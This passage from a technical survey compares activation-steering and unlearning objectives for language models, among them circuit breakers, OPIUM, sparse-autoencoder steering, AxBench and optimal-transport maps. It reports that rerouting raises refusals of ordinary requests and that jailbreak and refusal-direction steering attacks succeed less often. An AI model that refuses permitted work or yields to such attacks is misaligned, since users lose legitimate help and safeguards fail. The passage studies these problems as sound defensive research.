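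CUT's target preserves most of the original activation even on hazardous text. RMU's target preserves none of it, so only the retention penalty protects the model's other abilities. The length c also needs careful tuning, because activation sizes vary between models and layers. A variant called Adaptive RMU sets the target's length in proportion to that of the original activation.

### Representation rerouting

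*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar loss to stop chat models from giving harmful answers. Its method, representation rerouting, trains adapters on one set of harmful responses and a second set of ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful. For Llama-3, which already refuses many harmful requests, the second set also includes examples of correct refusals.

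The term that drives the change is the cosine similarity between the new and original activations on harmful text, with negative values counted as zero. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Any activation at right angles to the original therefore has zero loss, so the term does not specify a target activation. For example, if the original is (3, 4), both (−4, 3) and (−40, 30) have zero loss. Zou and colleagues did not control the length of the new activations and observed that it often increased dramatically.

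Only the retention penalty in this method is strictly a reconstruction term. It is the distance between the new and original activations on examples where the model's behavior should stay the same. Its weight rises from zero during training while the weight on the rerouting term falls to half its initial value, so the two weights are equal at the end.

The evaluation covered ten settings, one with no attack and nine with attacks that try to get harmful answers. On average, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. One attack was a form of steering that added or subtracted directions linked to refusal, and its success rate on Llama-3 fell from 91.2% to 8.7%.

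The capability scores barely changed. MT-Bench fell from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama-3. A Mistral model trained directly against one kind of attack scored 6.00 and still gave harmful answers 31.7% of the time. But rerouting also made the models refuse ordinary user requests more often, which capability tests would not show. Refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3.

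When the researchers left refusals out of the set of examples to keep, the model resisted attacks better but its capabilities declined. They also tried other terms to drive the change. Training with RMU's fixed random target failed to converge in their setting. Using a new random target at each step worked if all its values were positive, but failed if they were centred on zero.

### Later versions of the objective

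Several later methods are designed to disturb the model less than RMU. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for pushing activations in an arbitrary direction without selecting what to change. Its method scores each activation dimension by its importance to the hazardous text and builds a target that moves the important ones. The retention penalty is still the squared distance from the original activations.

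*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) proposes a weaker requirement. A model needs its activations to predict the next token, so the method, PINT, makes activations on hazardous text statistically independent of the next token. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, and proves that

HSIC ≤ L² × d × p_max × RMU's loss on the hazardous text

where L is a constant that depends on how HSIC compares activations, d is the number of dimensions, and p_max is the frequency of the most common token in the batch. If RMU's loss reaches zero, all the activations sit at a single point and can carry no information about the next token. The reverse does not hold: activations can be independent of the next token and still be spread out. If the aim is only to remove that information, RMU moves activations more than necessary.

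Another approach, in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), uses a null-space projection to confine changes to directions that the retained data does not use. On Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, the paper reports lower accuracy than RMU on the hazardous questions and slightly higher accuracy on MMLU. Its MMLU questions cover topics close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, where damage is most likely.

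A retention penalty can also apply to outputs. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) compares the changed model's output probabilities on retained text with the original model's. This lets activations move as long as the predictions stay the same.

### A retention penalty for a steering vector

In July 2026 the same kind of objective reached steering in the strict sense. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, leave all the model's weights frozen and train only the vector added to the activations. They start from a difference of means v_A, which has the desired effect but also a side effect. They then look for a vector v that minimizes

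‖z(v) − z(v_A)‖² on prompts where steering should work + λ‖z(v) − z(0)‖² on prompts where it should not

z is the activation of the prompt's last token at a later layer. The new vector must therefore match the original vector's effect on the first group of prompts and have no effect on the second. The procedure rescales v to the length of v_A after each training step, so training cannot reduce the side effect just by shrinking v.

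In the main experiment by Aravindan and colleagues, steering Qwen2.5-7B towards corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown) had the side effect of raising the share of harmful requests it answered from 28.7% to 45.0%. They trained a replacement vector on 32 harmless and 32 harmful prompts, and report that it preserved the desired effect and reduced harmful compliance to around the unsteered level or below. A simpler fix, removing the part of the vector that points along the refusal direction, did not fully restore safety on Qwen and weakened the desired effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

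They also tested the opposite problem, in which a vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse harmless ones.

| Model and vector | Harmless requests fully answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no vector | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal vector | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OPIUM | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no vector | 43.7% | 25.3% |
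| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal vector | 39.0% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OPIUM | 41.0% | 20.3% |

On Qwen, OPIUM keeps about a quarter of the full refusal vector's safety gain, but the model answers more harmless requests than it does unsteered. A weaker refusal vector would be unlikely to do that. The Llama result is less impressive. OPIUM keeps half the safety gain, and the model answers 41.0% of harmless requests. If the refusal vector's effects scale evenly with its strength, halving it would also keep half the gain, and the model would answer 41.4%. The comparison did not include a weaker vector.

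Each new steering vector needs its own training run, and Aravindan and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the later layer. The two sets of prompts can also conflict. For example, if a vector makes the model write in another language, its refusals should be in that language too, but the retention penalty pushes them towards English.

### Steering with a sparse autoencoder

Target fitting starts from a known behaviour. A sparse autoencoder starts from a large collection of unlabeled activations and learns features that may be useful for many behaviours. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature values z, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each feature value by that feature's direction and adds the results to a fixed vector b:

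ĥ = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + b

There are many more features than neurons. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses autoencoders with about 131,000 features for Gemma-2-9B, but only 10 or 11 are active for a typical activation. The sparsity penalty encourages features to have distinct meanings. After training, someone has to work out what each feature represents, usually from the texts that activate it most.

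To steer, researchers set one feature's value z_f to a chosen number c, decode the list, and pass the result to the next layer. But the rebuilt activation is never quite equal to the original. The difference, e = h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error. If the decoded activation simply replaces the original, the model receives

h − e + (c − z_f)w_f

The edit then removes e from every activation, even if c equals the feature's current value and the feature does not change. Any loss of quality could come from the missing error rather than from steering. Jørgensen and Hansen avoid this by adding e back, which leaves

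h' = h + (c − z_f)w_f

In an invented example, the original activation is (5, 2), its reconstruction is (4.6, 2.3), and the feature has direction (1, 0) and value 1. Raising the value to 3 should add (2, 0). With the reconstruction error added back, the result is (7, 2). Without it, the result is (6.6, 2.3), so the second neuron changes even though the feature does not involve it.

Once the error cancels, steering with an autoencoder moves an activation along a single direction. Unlike adding a fixed vector, the distance moved depends on the feature's current value, so an activation where the feature already equals c does not move. Some studies instead add the same multiple of w_f to every activation. In that case, the reconstruction objective affects steering only through the directions the autoencoder learned.

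### Testing whether an edit survives reconstruction

Changing a feature's value in the formula does not guarantee that the rest of the network will respond as if the feature had changed. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Activation to Intervention*, using image models, where the effect of an edit is easier to see. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations that an image encoder computes for each patch of a picture and on its summary vector for the whole image.

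They edited the patch activations by adding only the change in the chosen feature, which keeps the reconstruction error out of the edited activations. A separate decoder turned the edited activations into a new picture. In one case, raising a feature that seemed to relate to birds' tails made the tail feathers whiter, which showed that the feature represented their colour rather than the tail's position. They then ran the new picture back through the encoder and measured whether the feature had changed as intended.

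For features of single patches, the feature moved in the intended direction 64.4% of the time, compared with about half by chance. In 63.1% of cases, it kept moving that way as the edit grew stronger. For features of the summary vector, the figures were 87.0% and 73.9%. The edits changed these features indirectly, by combining many patch features that influence the summary. So the edits often work, but changing a feature's value does not give reliable control. The picture decoder also makes errors, which the test cannot separate from the autoencoder's.

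A comparison with gradient edits gives some support to directions learned by reconstruction. Gu and colleagues also moved the patch activations along the gradient, the direction that raises the summary feature fastest. The pictures collapsed once this movement exceeded about 1% of the overall size of the activations. When they used a combination of sparse features instead, the response kept increasing roughly steadily up to about 20%. Combinations of more than 32 features also changed the target more, relative to other features, than the gradient did. The test used 128 features from a single collection of bird photographs.

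### AxBench and the difference of means

For language models, a sparse autoencoder has to outperform methods that need much less compute. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with several of these methods on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts taken from published labels of autoencoder features. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that included the concept, and the model under test supplied 72 ordinary responses. These examples were enough to compute a difference of means or train a small classifier.

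The benchmark tests concept detection and steering. In concept detection, each method scores texts by how strongly they express a concept. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, so 0.5 is chance. In steering, the model answers ten ordinary instructions while the method steers it toward the concept. A judge model gives each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. The researchers chose the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept on half the instructions and reported results on the other half.

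| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edit to activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (trained adapters on weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained single direction) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using the labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
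| Linear classifier's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The difference of means had the highest average score for detection and beat the autoencoder at steering, although it needs no training. It steered better at the earlier of the two layers in both models, scoring 0.297 against 0.178 in the smaller model and 0.322 against 0.158 in the larger one. But it steered well only in comparison with other vectors that take little compute to find. Each answer's score is the harmonic mean of its ratings on three criteria, which is either zero or at least 1. The average of 0.239 across these four settings therefore means that at least three quarters of the answers scored zero on at least one criterion.

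Using the labeled examples to choose a feature raised the autoencoder's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve its steering. The linear classifier was also excellent at detection and poor at steering. Steering along a direction that identifies a concept therefore does not necessarily produce that concept.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder performed poorly partly because of its feature labels. A program wrote the labels from the texts that activate each feature, and they often describe a particular word instead of a broader idea. Their version of feature steering adds the feature's direction to the activations, so reconstruction error does not explain the poor results.

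Jørgensen and Hansen tested the effect of better labels on steering. They used the tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each feature, they measured how often it was active in each post and found the tag that best matched this pattern. They also required evidence that the feature affects the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. For several sites, steering with these features scored well above the original autoencoder result and close to AxBench's LoRA result, but below prompting.

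This shows that some autoencoder features steer much better than AxBench's average suggests, but the comparison is not like-for-like, because the LoRA scores come from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also did better with the new labels, which suggests that topics like baseball are easier to insert. Still, the gap between features and prompting in how well they included the concept mostly closed, which favours the new method. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate strength for each feature and describe AxBench as using one for all of them. But Wu and colleagues also chose a strength for each concept, so this does not explain the improvement.

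The sparsity penalty may not be important for steering. Autoencoders that use more features at a time steered about as well as the sparsest ones. Unlike a difference of means, a method that keeps only its 50 best matches cannot steer towards an arbitrary concept. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

### Training on outputs instead of activations

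The best methods in AxBench after prompting reconstruct no activations. Researchers train them on the model's output, and the activations can go wherever they need to. The supervised steering vector in AxBench is the simplest example. The procedure adds a vector w to every activation and adjusts w to maximize the probability of responses that contain the concept:

sum of log P(next token of the response | the text so far, with w added)

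This formula has no target activation or retention penalty. ReFT-r1 trains a single direction in a similar way but also uses it to detect the concept, and adds more of the direction when the detection score is high. Its penalty keeps most detection scores near zero, much like an autoencoder's sparsity penalty, but ReFT-r1 does not rebuild an activation, so it is not regularized reconstruction. LoReFT trains a more flexible edit on the same kind of responses.

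A preference-trained vector uses pairs of answers. Its loss is

−log [P(preferred answer) / (P(preferred answer) + P(other answer))]

and it falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer.

Training on outputs targets the behaviour directly, which may explain why LoReFT and ReFT-r1 did well. But it is not always better, since the supervised steering vector had the lowest steering score in the table. Without a retention penalty, the loss does nothing to prevent side effects on other inputs.

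### Replacing part of the model

Supervised transcoder replacement (*STR*; Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines sparse features with training on outputs. It is based on the idea that side effects occur because different behaviours share the same neurons. The method replaces the part of the model that receives the steering vector, rather than looking for a better vector.

In one layer, the method replaces the multilayer perceptron, which processes each token's vector separately, with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses sparse features to predict the perceptron's output from its input. The transcoders have 65,536 features for the Gemma models and 131,072 for Llama. Steering can change only 256 of these features, selected by comparing preferred and contrasting answers.

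The rest of the model stays frozen while the transcoder trains together with a temporary steering vector. The loss has three parts with equal weight:

- With steering on, the model should prefer the corrigible answer to multiple-choice questions.
- With steering on, its output probabilities on harmful requests should match those of the original, unsteered model.
- With steering off, its output probabilities on all kinds of training text should match the original's.

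STR then freezes the transcoder, discards the temporary vector and fits a new one with an ordinary steering method. Unlike feature steering with the error added back, STR passes on the transcoder's output uncorrected. Any error in imitating the perceptron therefore stays in the model, and the third part of the loss has to keep it harmless.

Yu and colleagues tested three ways of fitting the vector: a difference of means, a preference-trained vector and OPIUM. They trained on harmful requests from one dataset and tested on 1,073 requests from three others. In the table, "corrigible" is the average probability of the corrigible answer, and "harmful" is how often the model complied with harmful requests.

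| Vector and model | Gemma-3-4B: corrigible | Harmful | Llama-3.1-8B: corrigible | Harmful | Gemma-3-12B: corrigible | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, original | 77.1% | 11.4% | 76.7% | 17.2% | 73.2% | 10.9% |
| None, STR | 78.5% | 10.9% | 79.3% | 16.3% | 78.2% | 11.1% |
| Difference of means, original | 80.3% | 45.9% | 83.2% | 25.8% | 81.5% | 32.8% |
| Difference of means, STR | 79.5% | 14.5% | 82.2% | 14.4% | 84.1% | 12.3% |
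| Preference-trained, original | 79.7% | 42.5% | 74.1% | 20.4% | 82.0% | 35.0% |
| Preference-trained, STR | 79.6% | 14.4% | 84.7% | 15.4% | 84.1% | 12.9% |
| OPIUM, original | 80.7% | 38.9% | 80.8% | 17.4% | 81.4% | 26.3% |
| OPIUM, STR | 79.4% | 13.8% | 80.2% | 16.5% | 84.1% | 12.4% |

On the original Gemma-3-4B, steering with a difference-of-means vector made the model three points more corrigible but quadrupled its harmful compliance. With STR, most of the increase in harmful compliance disappeared and the corrigibility score barely changed. The other vectors show a similar pattern on both Gemma models. On Llama, the preference-trained vector made the original model less corrigible than it was without steering, but it increased the replacement model's corrigibility.

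Installing the transcoder accounts for part of the gain in corrigibility. On Gemma-3-12B, it raised the score by five points before any steering, nearly half of the eleven-point gain from the preference-trained vector with STR. Turning steering off therefore does not fully restore the original behaviour.

The protection extends to harmful requests from new sources, but the transcoder also trained on harmful requests. Yu and colleagues report no test of general capability, such as MMLU, so STR may have side effects on behaviours its training did not cover. All the steered results use the same strength. On the Gemma models, the transcoder prevents feature values from falling below zero, which can make the edit smaller than intended.

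The OPIUM results on the original models are a second test of a retention penalty on activations. On Llama, OPIUM removed nearly all of the extra harmful compliance caused by the difference of means. It removed only about a fifth on Gemma-3-4B and less than a third on Gemma-3-12B, while STR removed over 90% on both. But STR retrains a whole component, whereas OPIUM adjusts a single vector, so the comparison cannot show whether a retention penalty works better on outputs than on activations.

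## How the two objectives differ

The objectives are easiest to compare if both train the same thing: a steering map T, applied at the layer where researchers recorded the activations. The transport objective is then

minimize the average of ‖x − T(x)‖² over source activations x, subject to T#p = q

and target fitting with a retention penalty is

minimize the average of ‖T(x) − t(x)‖² over source activations x + λ × the average of ‖T(c) − c‖² over activations c to keep

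where t(x) is the target that researchers picked for x. A sparse autoencoder's loss does not enter the comparison, because it rebuilds activations without moving them towards a behaviour.

| | Transport | Target fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Where a source activation should go | The optimization decides | Researchers decide beforehand |
| What has to match | The distribution of all edited activations | Each edited activation, with its own target |
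| Whose movement counts against the map | Source activations | Activations to keep |

If every edited activation reaches its target exactly, the edited distribution equals the distribution of the targets. But this is the desired distribution q only if the targets are activations the model computes on desired text. For example, there may be no text that produces LoRRA's constructed targets.

### Choosing the pairs

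Suppose one neuron takes the values 0, 2 and 4 on three toxic sentences, and 5, 6 and 10 on three non-toxic ones. Fitting a straight line T(x) = ωx + β by least squares requires first pairing each toxic value with a different non-toxic value. The table shows two of the six possible pairings.

| Pairs | Fitted map | Outputs for 0, 2 and 4 | Total squared error | Mean squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
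| 0→5, 2→6, 4→10 | 1.25x + 4.5 | 4.5, 7, 9.5 | 1.5 | 25.2 |
| 0→10, 2→6, 4→5 | −1.25x + 9.5 | 9.5, 7, 4.5 | 1.5 | 38.5 |

The two maps produce the same three numbers with the same error, so neither the squared error nor the output distribution favours one over the other. They differ in how far they move the values. Transport prefers the first map because it keeps the values in order and so moves them less. Target fitting has no such preference, and returns whichever map suits the pairs it receives. (No straight line turns 0, 2 and 4 into exactly 5, 6 and 10, so both maps only approximate the transport constraint.)

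Minimizing movement does not always determine a single map. Tanguy, Desolneux and Delon (2024), in *Constrained Approximate Optimal Transport Maps*, give an example with two source points at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and two target points at (0, −1) and (0, 1). There are two ways to pair them, and all four possible moves have the same length, so both maps are optimal.

The choice of pairs has no effect if the map can only add a constant, because the average difference between paired values equals the difference of means for any pairing. Both maps in the table, for example, move the values by 5 on average. *One Vector or Many?* proves a similar result for clusters. If each source cluster moves to the average of the places where a transport plan sends it, the average move, weighted by cluster size, equals the difference of means under every plan. A better pairing can therefore help only a map that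 moves different activations by different amounts.

### From a plan to a map

Barycentric projection turns a transport plan into a steering map by averaging the places where the plan sends each activation. If the plan sends an amount π(x, y) from x to each target y, the projection is

T̄(x) = the average of all targets y, weighted by π(x, y)

*Large-Scale Optimal Transport and Mapping Estimation* (2017) describes the plan as a weighted one-to-many map. The projection takes the weighted average of each activation's destinations, which gives an ordinary map with one output per input. For example, if the plan sends three quarters of an activation's mass to 4 and one quarter to 8, the projection sends the activation to 5.

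An average is also the point with the smallest mean squared distance to a set of values. So once the plan is fixed, barycentric projection is the map that minimizes the squared reconstruction error, as Abdullaev and colleagues note when they derive their clustered steering map from it. Tanguy and colleagues extend this to restricted maps, such as straight lines, by splitting the error in two:

average of ‖T(x) − y‖² over the plan = average of ‖T(x) − T̄(x)‖² over the source + a term that does not depend on T

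Fitting T to every pair in the plan therefore gives the same result as fitting it to the projection.

Tanguy and colleagues write distribution matching as a minimization over both the map and the plan. Target fitting solves half of this problem by finding the best map for a fixed plan. An algorithm for the full problem can alternate between fitting a map and pairing its outputs with the targets as closely as possible overall, until neither the map nor the pairing changes.

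In the example, if the procedure starts from the pairs 0→6, 2→5 and 4→10, least squares gives T(x) = x + 5, with outputs 5, 7 and 9. The nearest arrangement of the targets is 5, 6 and 10, so the pairs change to the sorted ones, and the second fit gives 1.25x + 4.5. If the procedure instead starts from 0→10, 2→6 and 4→5, the first fit is −1.25x + 9.5. No other pairing brings its outputs closer to the targets, so the procedure stops there. It chooses new pairs using only the edited values, so it never counts the extra distance that the reversed map moves them from their original positions. Tanguy and colleagues start from the optimal transport plan between the original distributions and, in their main algorithm, allow only gradients of convex functions, which rules out the reversal.

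### What averaging loses

In one dimension, the optimal transport plan is the only pairing needed. Tanguy and colleagues prove that, among non-decreasing maps, the one fitted to this plan's barycentric projection matches the target distribution most closely.

This fails in two dimensions. In their counterexample, two thirds of the source activations are at (0, 0) and one third are at (1, 0). Two thirds of the target activations are also at (0, 0), and one third are at (−1, 10). The optimal transport plan moves half of the activations at the origin to (−1, 10) and those at (1, 0) to the origin. Averaging then sends everything at the origin to (−0.5, 5), where there are no target activations. The squared Wasserstein distance between the result and the target is about 16.8. A map that leaves the origin fixed and sends (1, 0) to (0, 10) reduces it to 0.33.

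Averaging can even cancel the edit. In Peyré's example, a line segment splits equally to the left and right. Each point's two destinations average to the point itself, so the projection leaves every point where it was.

A milder version of the problem affects most fitted maps. When least squares fits a straight line, the variance of the outputs equals the variance of the targets minus the mean squared error. The targets 5, 6 and 10 have a variance of 4.67. Fitting the line to the sorted pairs gives outputs with a variance of 4.17, while fitting it to the pairs 0→6, 2→5 and 4→10 gives a variance of only 2.67. If every source value has all three targets as equally weighted partners, the best map sends everything to 7, so the outputs have zero variance. The Gaussian formula would use a slope of 1.32 for these values and match the target variance exactly. The less accurately source values predict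 their partners, the more the fitted outputs shrink towards the target mean.

Barycentric projection works well when the plan sends each activation to a small region. *Rates of Estimation of Optimal Transport Maps using Plug-in Estimators* (2021) notes that the projection may not satisfy the transport constraint but equals the optimal map whenever one exists.

A plan computed from recorded activations doesn't specify where to move any others, which is a practical difficulty because nearly every activation during generation is new. *Entropic estimation of optimal transport maps* (2021) addresses this with a formula that computes weights on the recorded targets for any input, so it can map a new activation to their weighted average. The clustered map of Abdullaev and colleagues bases its weights on the distance to each cluster. A fitted straight line applies to new values without any extra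 step.

### Paired and unpaired examples

Sometimes the examples come in pairs. Suppose each toxic sentence has a polite rewrite with the same meaning, and the values for the three rewrites are 10, 6 and 5, in that order. The fit to these pairs is −1.25x + 9.5, with a total squared error of 1.5. The transport map, 1.25x + 4.5, produces the same three values as the fit but assigns them to the sentences in reverse order. It moves the first sentence to 4.5, which is close to the third sentence's rewrite at 5 but far from the first sentence's own rewrite at 10. Its total squared error on these pairs is 51.5.

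A real activation also encodes what the sentence is about, so this kind of error could change the topic as well as the tone. The transport constraint does not rule this out, because it depends only on the distribution of polite activations, not on which sentence each one belongs to. If the goal is to change the tone but keep the meaning, the known pairs contain information that the optimal transport plan may discard.

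How often the cheapest plan mismatches pairs depends on how rewriting changes the activations. If rewriting adds the same vector to each one, the plan recovers the correct pairs, since a constant shift is an optimal transport map. It mismatches them when rewriting changes the order or arrangement of the activations, as in the example. Researchers with paired data could check this by computing the cheapest plan and counting how many true pairs it keeps. SAKE has such pairs because it runs each prompt with and without an instruction, but its Gaussian map doesn't use them. Shuffling the prompts in one of the two sets would leave the map unchanged.

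Most toxicity data has no natural pairs, so paired reconstruction is not defined for it. The toxic and non-toxic sentences come from different people writing about different things, and Rodríguez and colleagues treat the two sets as separate samples. *The Monge Gap* (Uscidda and Cuturi, 2023) similarly describes learning a map from paired samples as simple regression, whereas unmatched samples require a method that compares distributions. Pairing the sentences at random would not help, because with enough data the fitted map would approach one that sends every input to the target mean.

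Target fitting can still work without pairs if researchers construct the targets, as LoRRA and RMU do. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also constructs its targets. To make models refuse harmful requests, it learns to add the same refusal vector to the activation of every malicious prompt. This avoids the pairing problem, but any error in the refusal vector becomes an error in the targets.

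### Protecting other inputs

The transport cost measures movement only on source inputs. Suppose the three non-toxic values 5, 6 and 10 should stay as they are. The map 1.25x + 4.5 sends them to 10.75, 12 and 17, a mean squared movement of 39.4. This is larger than the mean squared movement of the toxic values, and the transport cost includes none of it.

A retention penalty adds the movement of non-toxic values to the objective. With the sorted pairs and λ = 1, least squares gives a map of about 0.40x + 5.18. The mean squared movement of the non-toxic values falls from 39.4 to 2.7, but the toxic values become 5.2, 6.0 and 6.8, and their total squared error rises from 1.5 to 10.3. The penalty weakens the edit because a single straight line cannot move the low values up by 5 and leave the high values unchanged.

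A map with more freedom can avoid this compromise. For toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues edit a value only if it lies within the range of the source examples. In the invented data that range is 0 to 4, so the non-toxic values would not move. In real data the toxic and non-toxic ranges usually overlap, and this rule would still edit non-toxic values inside the overlap.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS) instead trains a gate, a number for each token that scales how far the map moves that token's activation. One version combines the two kinds of objective. It builds on LinEAS, a method from *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025). LinEAS trains maps at several layers together to reduce the Wasserstein distance, computed separately for each neuron, between edited source activations and target activations.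 DSAS adds a gate to each map and a retention penalty on a third set of examples, the controls. The source term has to compare distributions because the toxic sentences aren't paired with target sentences, but each control activation should keep its original value, so the retention penalty can compare individual activations.

When the gates were trained without the retention penalty, they opened almost fully for all inputs, and the method became ordinary LinEAS again. This happened because the distributional term did not push the gates to close.

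The experiment used 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic targets and 32 non-toxic controls. For each method, the table gives the lowest share of toxic continuations it reached while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
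| LinEAS, gates trained separately | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |
| LinEAS, gates trained with the retention penalty | 5.2% | 1.6% | 12.9% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |

Both kinds of gate improve on plain LinEAS in all three models. The separately trained gates are classifiers that learn to tell toxic sentences from controls. They use no retention penalty but do about as well as the gates trained with one. The gain therefore seems to come from using control examples to decide when to steer, and a retention penalty is one way to do that. The row for the retention penalty uses one of the two gate functions tested. The other reached 0.9% on Gemma but did worse on both Qwen models.

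AlphaSteer replaces the retention penalty with a hard constraint. It adds Δh to an activation h, where Δ is a matrix that must satisfy Δh = 0 for every recorded benign activation, so steering leaves those activations unchanged. Among the matrices that meet this constraint, it picks one that makes Δh approximately equal to the refusal vector r on malicious prompts, with a penalty on the size of Δ to limit overfitting.

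In an invented example with two neurons, benign activations have the form (a, 0) and malicious ones (a, 3). The edit can add r multiplied by a third of the second neuron's value, whatever the first neuron's value is. This leaves benign activations unchanged and moves malicious ones by r. Because Δ is linear, it also leaves any linear combination of the recorded benign activations unchanged. But adding one benign activation at (1, 1) would force Δ to zero, because the benign activations would then span both dimensions. A weighted penalty would allow a small change to that activation and keep most of the edit.

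The hard constraint did worse than the gates in the toxicity comparison, but the methods also differ in many other ways. AlphaSteer's matrix has an entry for every pair of neurons, and *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* argues that this makes the method prone to overfitting when data is scarce. Sheng and colleagues designed it for refusing harmful requests, not for making text less toxic.

LinEAS has its own optional penalty on the coefficients of the map. For each neuron, it adds |ω − 1| and |β|, which are both zero if the map leaves the neuron unchanged. Giving the penalty a large weight turns off the edit to most neurons. The penalty limits the map on all inputs without requiring control examples, but it does not measure how far activations move. If every value in the example were 100 higher, the best-fitting line would be 1.25x − 20.5, and the penalty would rise from 4.75 to 20.75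 even though each value would move as far as before.

### Relaxing the transport constraint

The transport definition also has a hard constraint, T#p = q, which simple maps usually cannot meet. A gap in the target makes it hard for smooth maps to meet. Tanguy and colleagues illustrate this with a source spread evenly between −1 and 1 and a target split equally between the intervals 2 to 4 and 6 to 8. The optimal map jumps from 4 to 6 at zero. A map with a slope of at most 8 cannot jump, so if it reaches both intervals, it must place at least an eighth of the source activations in the gap.

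A natural relaxation is to drop the constraint and minimize a weighted sum:

squared Wasserstein distance from the edited source to the target + λ × average of ‖x − T(x)‖²

The second term always pulls the map towards the identity, which leaves activations unchanged. If T can only add a constant s and the means are 5 apart, the best value is s = 5/(1 + λ), so with λ = 1 the map covers only half the distance. For transport maps in general, the solution is the optimal transport map applied at strength α = 1/(1 + λ). Lowering the strength of a transport map is therefore equivalent to increasing the penalty on movement.

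Uscidda and Cuturi replace this penalty with one that does not shorten the map. The Monge gap is the average cost of the movement that T makes, minus the lowest cost of reaching the same outputs from the same inputs:

Monge gap of T = average of ‖x − T(x)‖² − W₂(p, T#p)²

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when T is an optimal map from the source distribution to the distribution it produces. In the worked example, the map 1.25x + 4.5 has a gap of zero. The reversed map −1.25x + 9.5 produces the same outputs, but its transport cost is 38.5 instead of 25.2, so its gap is 13.3. Any constant shift has a gap of zero, so the best shift in the example is 5 for any weight on the gap.

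Minimizing a distance to the target plus λ times the Monge gap thus gives the optimal map for every positive λ, provided that such a map exists and the family of maps includes it. With the plain movement penalty, this happens only in the limit as λ approaches zero. (Uscidda and Cuturi print the limit as infinity, but for the loss as they write it, an infinite weight would stop all movement.)

"The Monge Gap: A Regularizer to Learn All Transport Maps" tests its method on artificial distributions with known optimal maps, in up to 256 dimensions. A neural network trained only to match the target distribution learned an arbitrary map that was a poor approximation of the optimal one. With the Monge gap and a second penalty that encourages the form of an optimal map, the network beat all the alternatives from 16 dimensions upwards. In 32 dimensions, it did well over a wide range of penalty weights.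 It also predicted cells' responses to cancer treatments better than the alternatives did. None of these experiments involved language models, whose activations have thousands of dimensions.

The Monge gap penalizes only movement that could be avoided by assigning the same outputs to different inputs, so it does not replace a retention penalty. Uscidda and Cuturi allow the gap to be computed on any reference set of inputs, including ones that should stay the same, but even a large constant shift of those inputs has a gap of zero.

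## Transport computed neuron by neuron

A full transport map needs more data than researchers usually have for steering. A layer of Gemma2-2B has about 2,300 neurons, and Rodríguez and colleagues typically represent a behaviour with a few hundred sentences. Even the Gaussian map, which uses only the means and covariances of the two distributions, depends on about 2.6 million covariances for each distribution. Without the Gaussian assumption, the map is much harder to estimate. If a distribution fills d dimensions, the Wasserstein distance between it and a sample of n points shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d), so halving that distance takes 2^d times as many points. This factor is about a thousand in 10 dimensions and has almost 700 digits in 2,300 dimensions. Activations may vary mainly in far fewer directions, which would reduce the amount of data needed, but a few hundred sentences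 would still be a small sample.

The Gaussian map is also hard to use in practice because its matrix A has about 5.3 million entries per layer, and the model would have to multiply by it at every token. Rodríguez and colleagues also edit many layers at once and fit each map to activations that earlier maps have already changed, so errors in one map carry over to the next. Their method, Activation Transport (AcT), avoids high-dimensional estimation by solving a separate one-dimensional transport problem for each neuron.

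### One straight line per neuron

For each example sentence, AcT averages a neuron's values over all the tokens. This gives every neuron a list of source values a and a list of target values b. The least-cost map in one dimension preserves order, and its formula is

T(x) = Q_target(F_source(x))

F_source(x) is the share of source values at or below x, and Q_target converts a share back into a value of the target.

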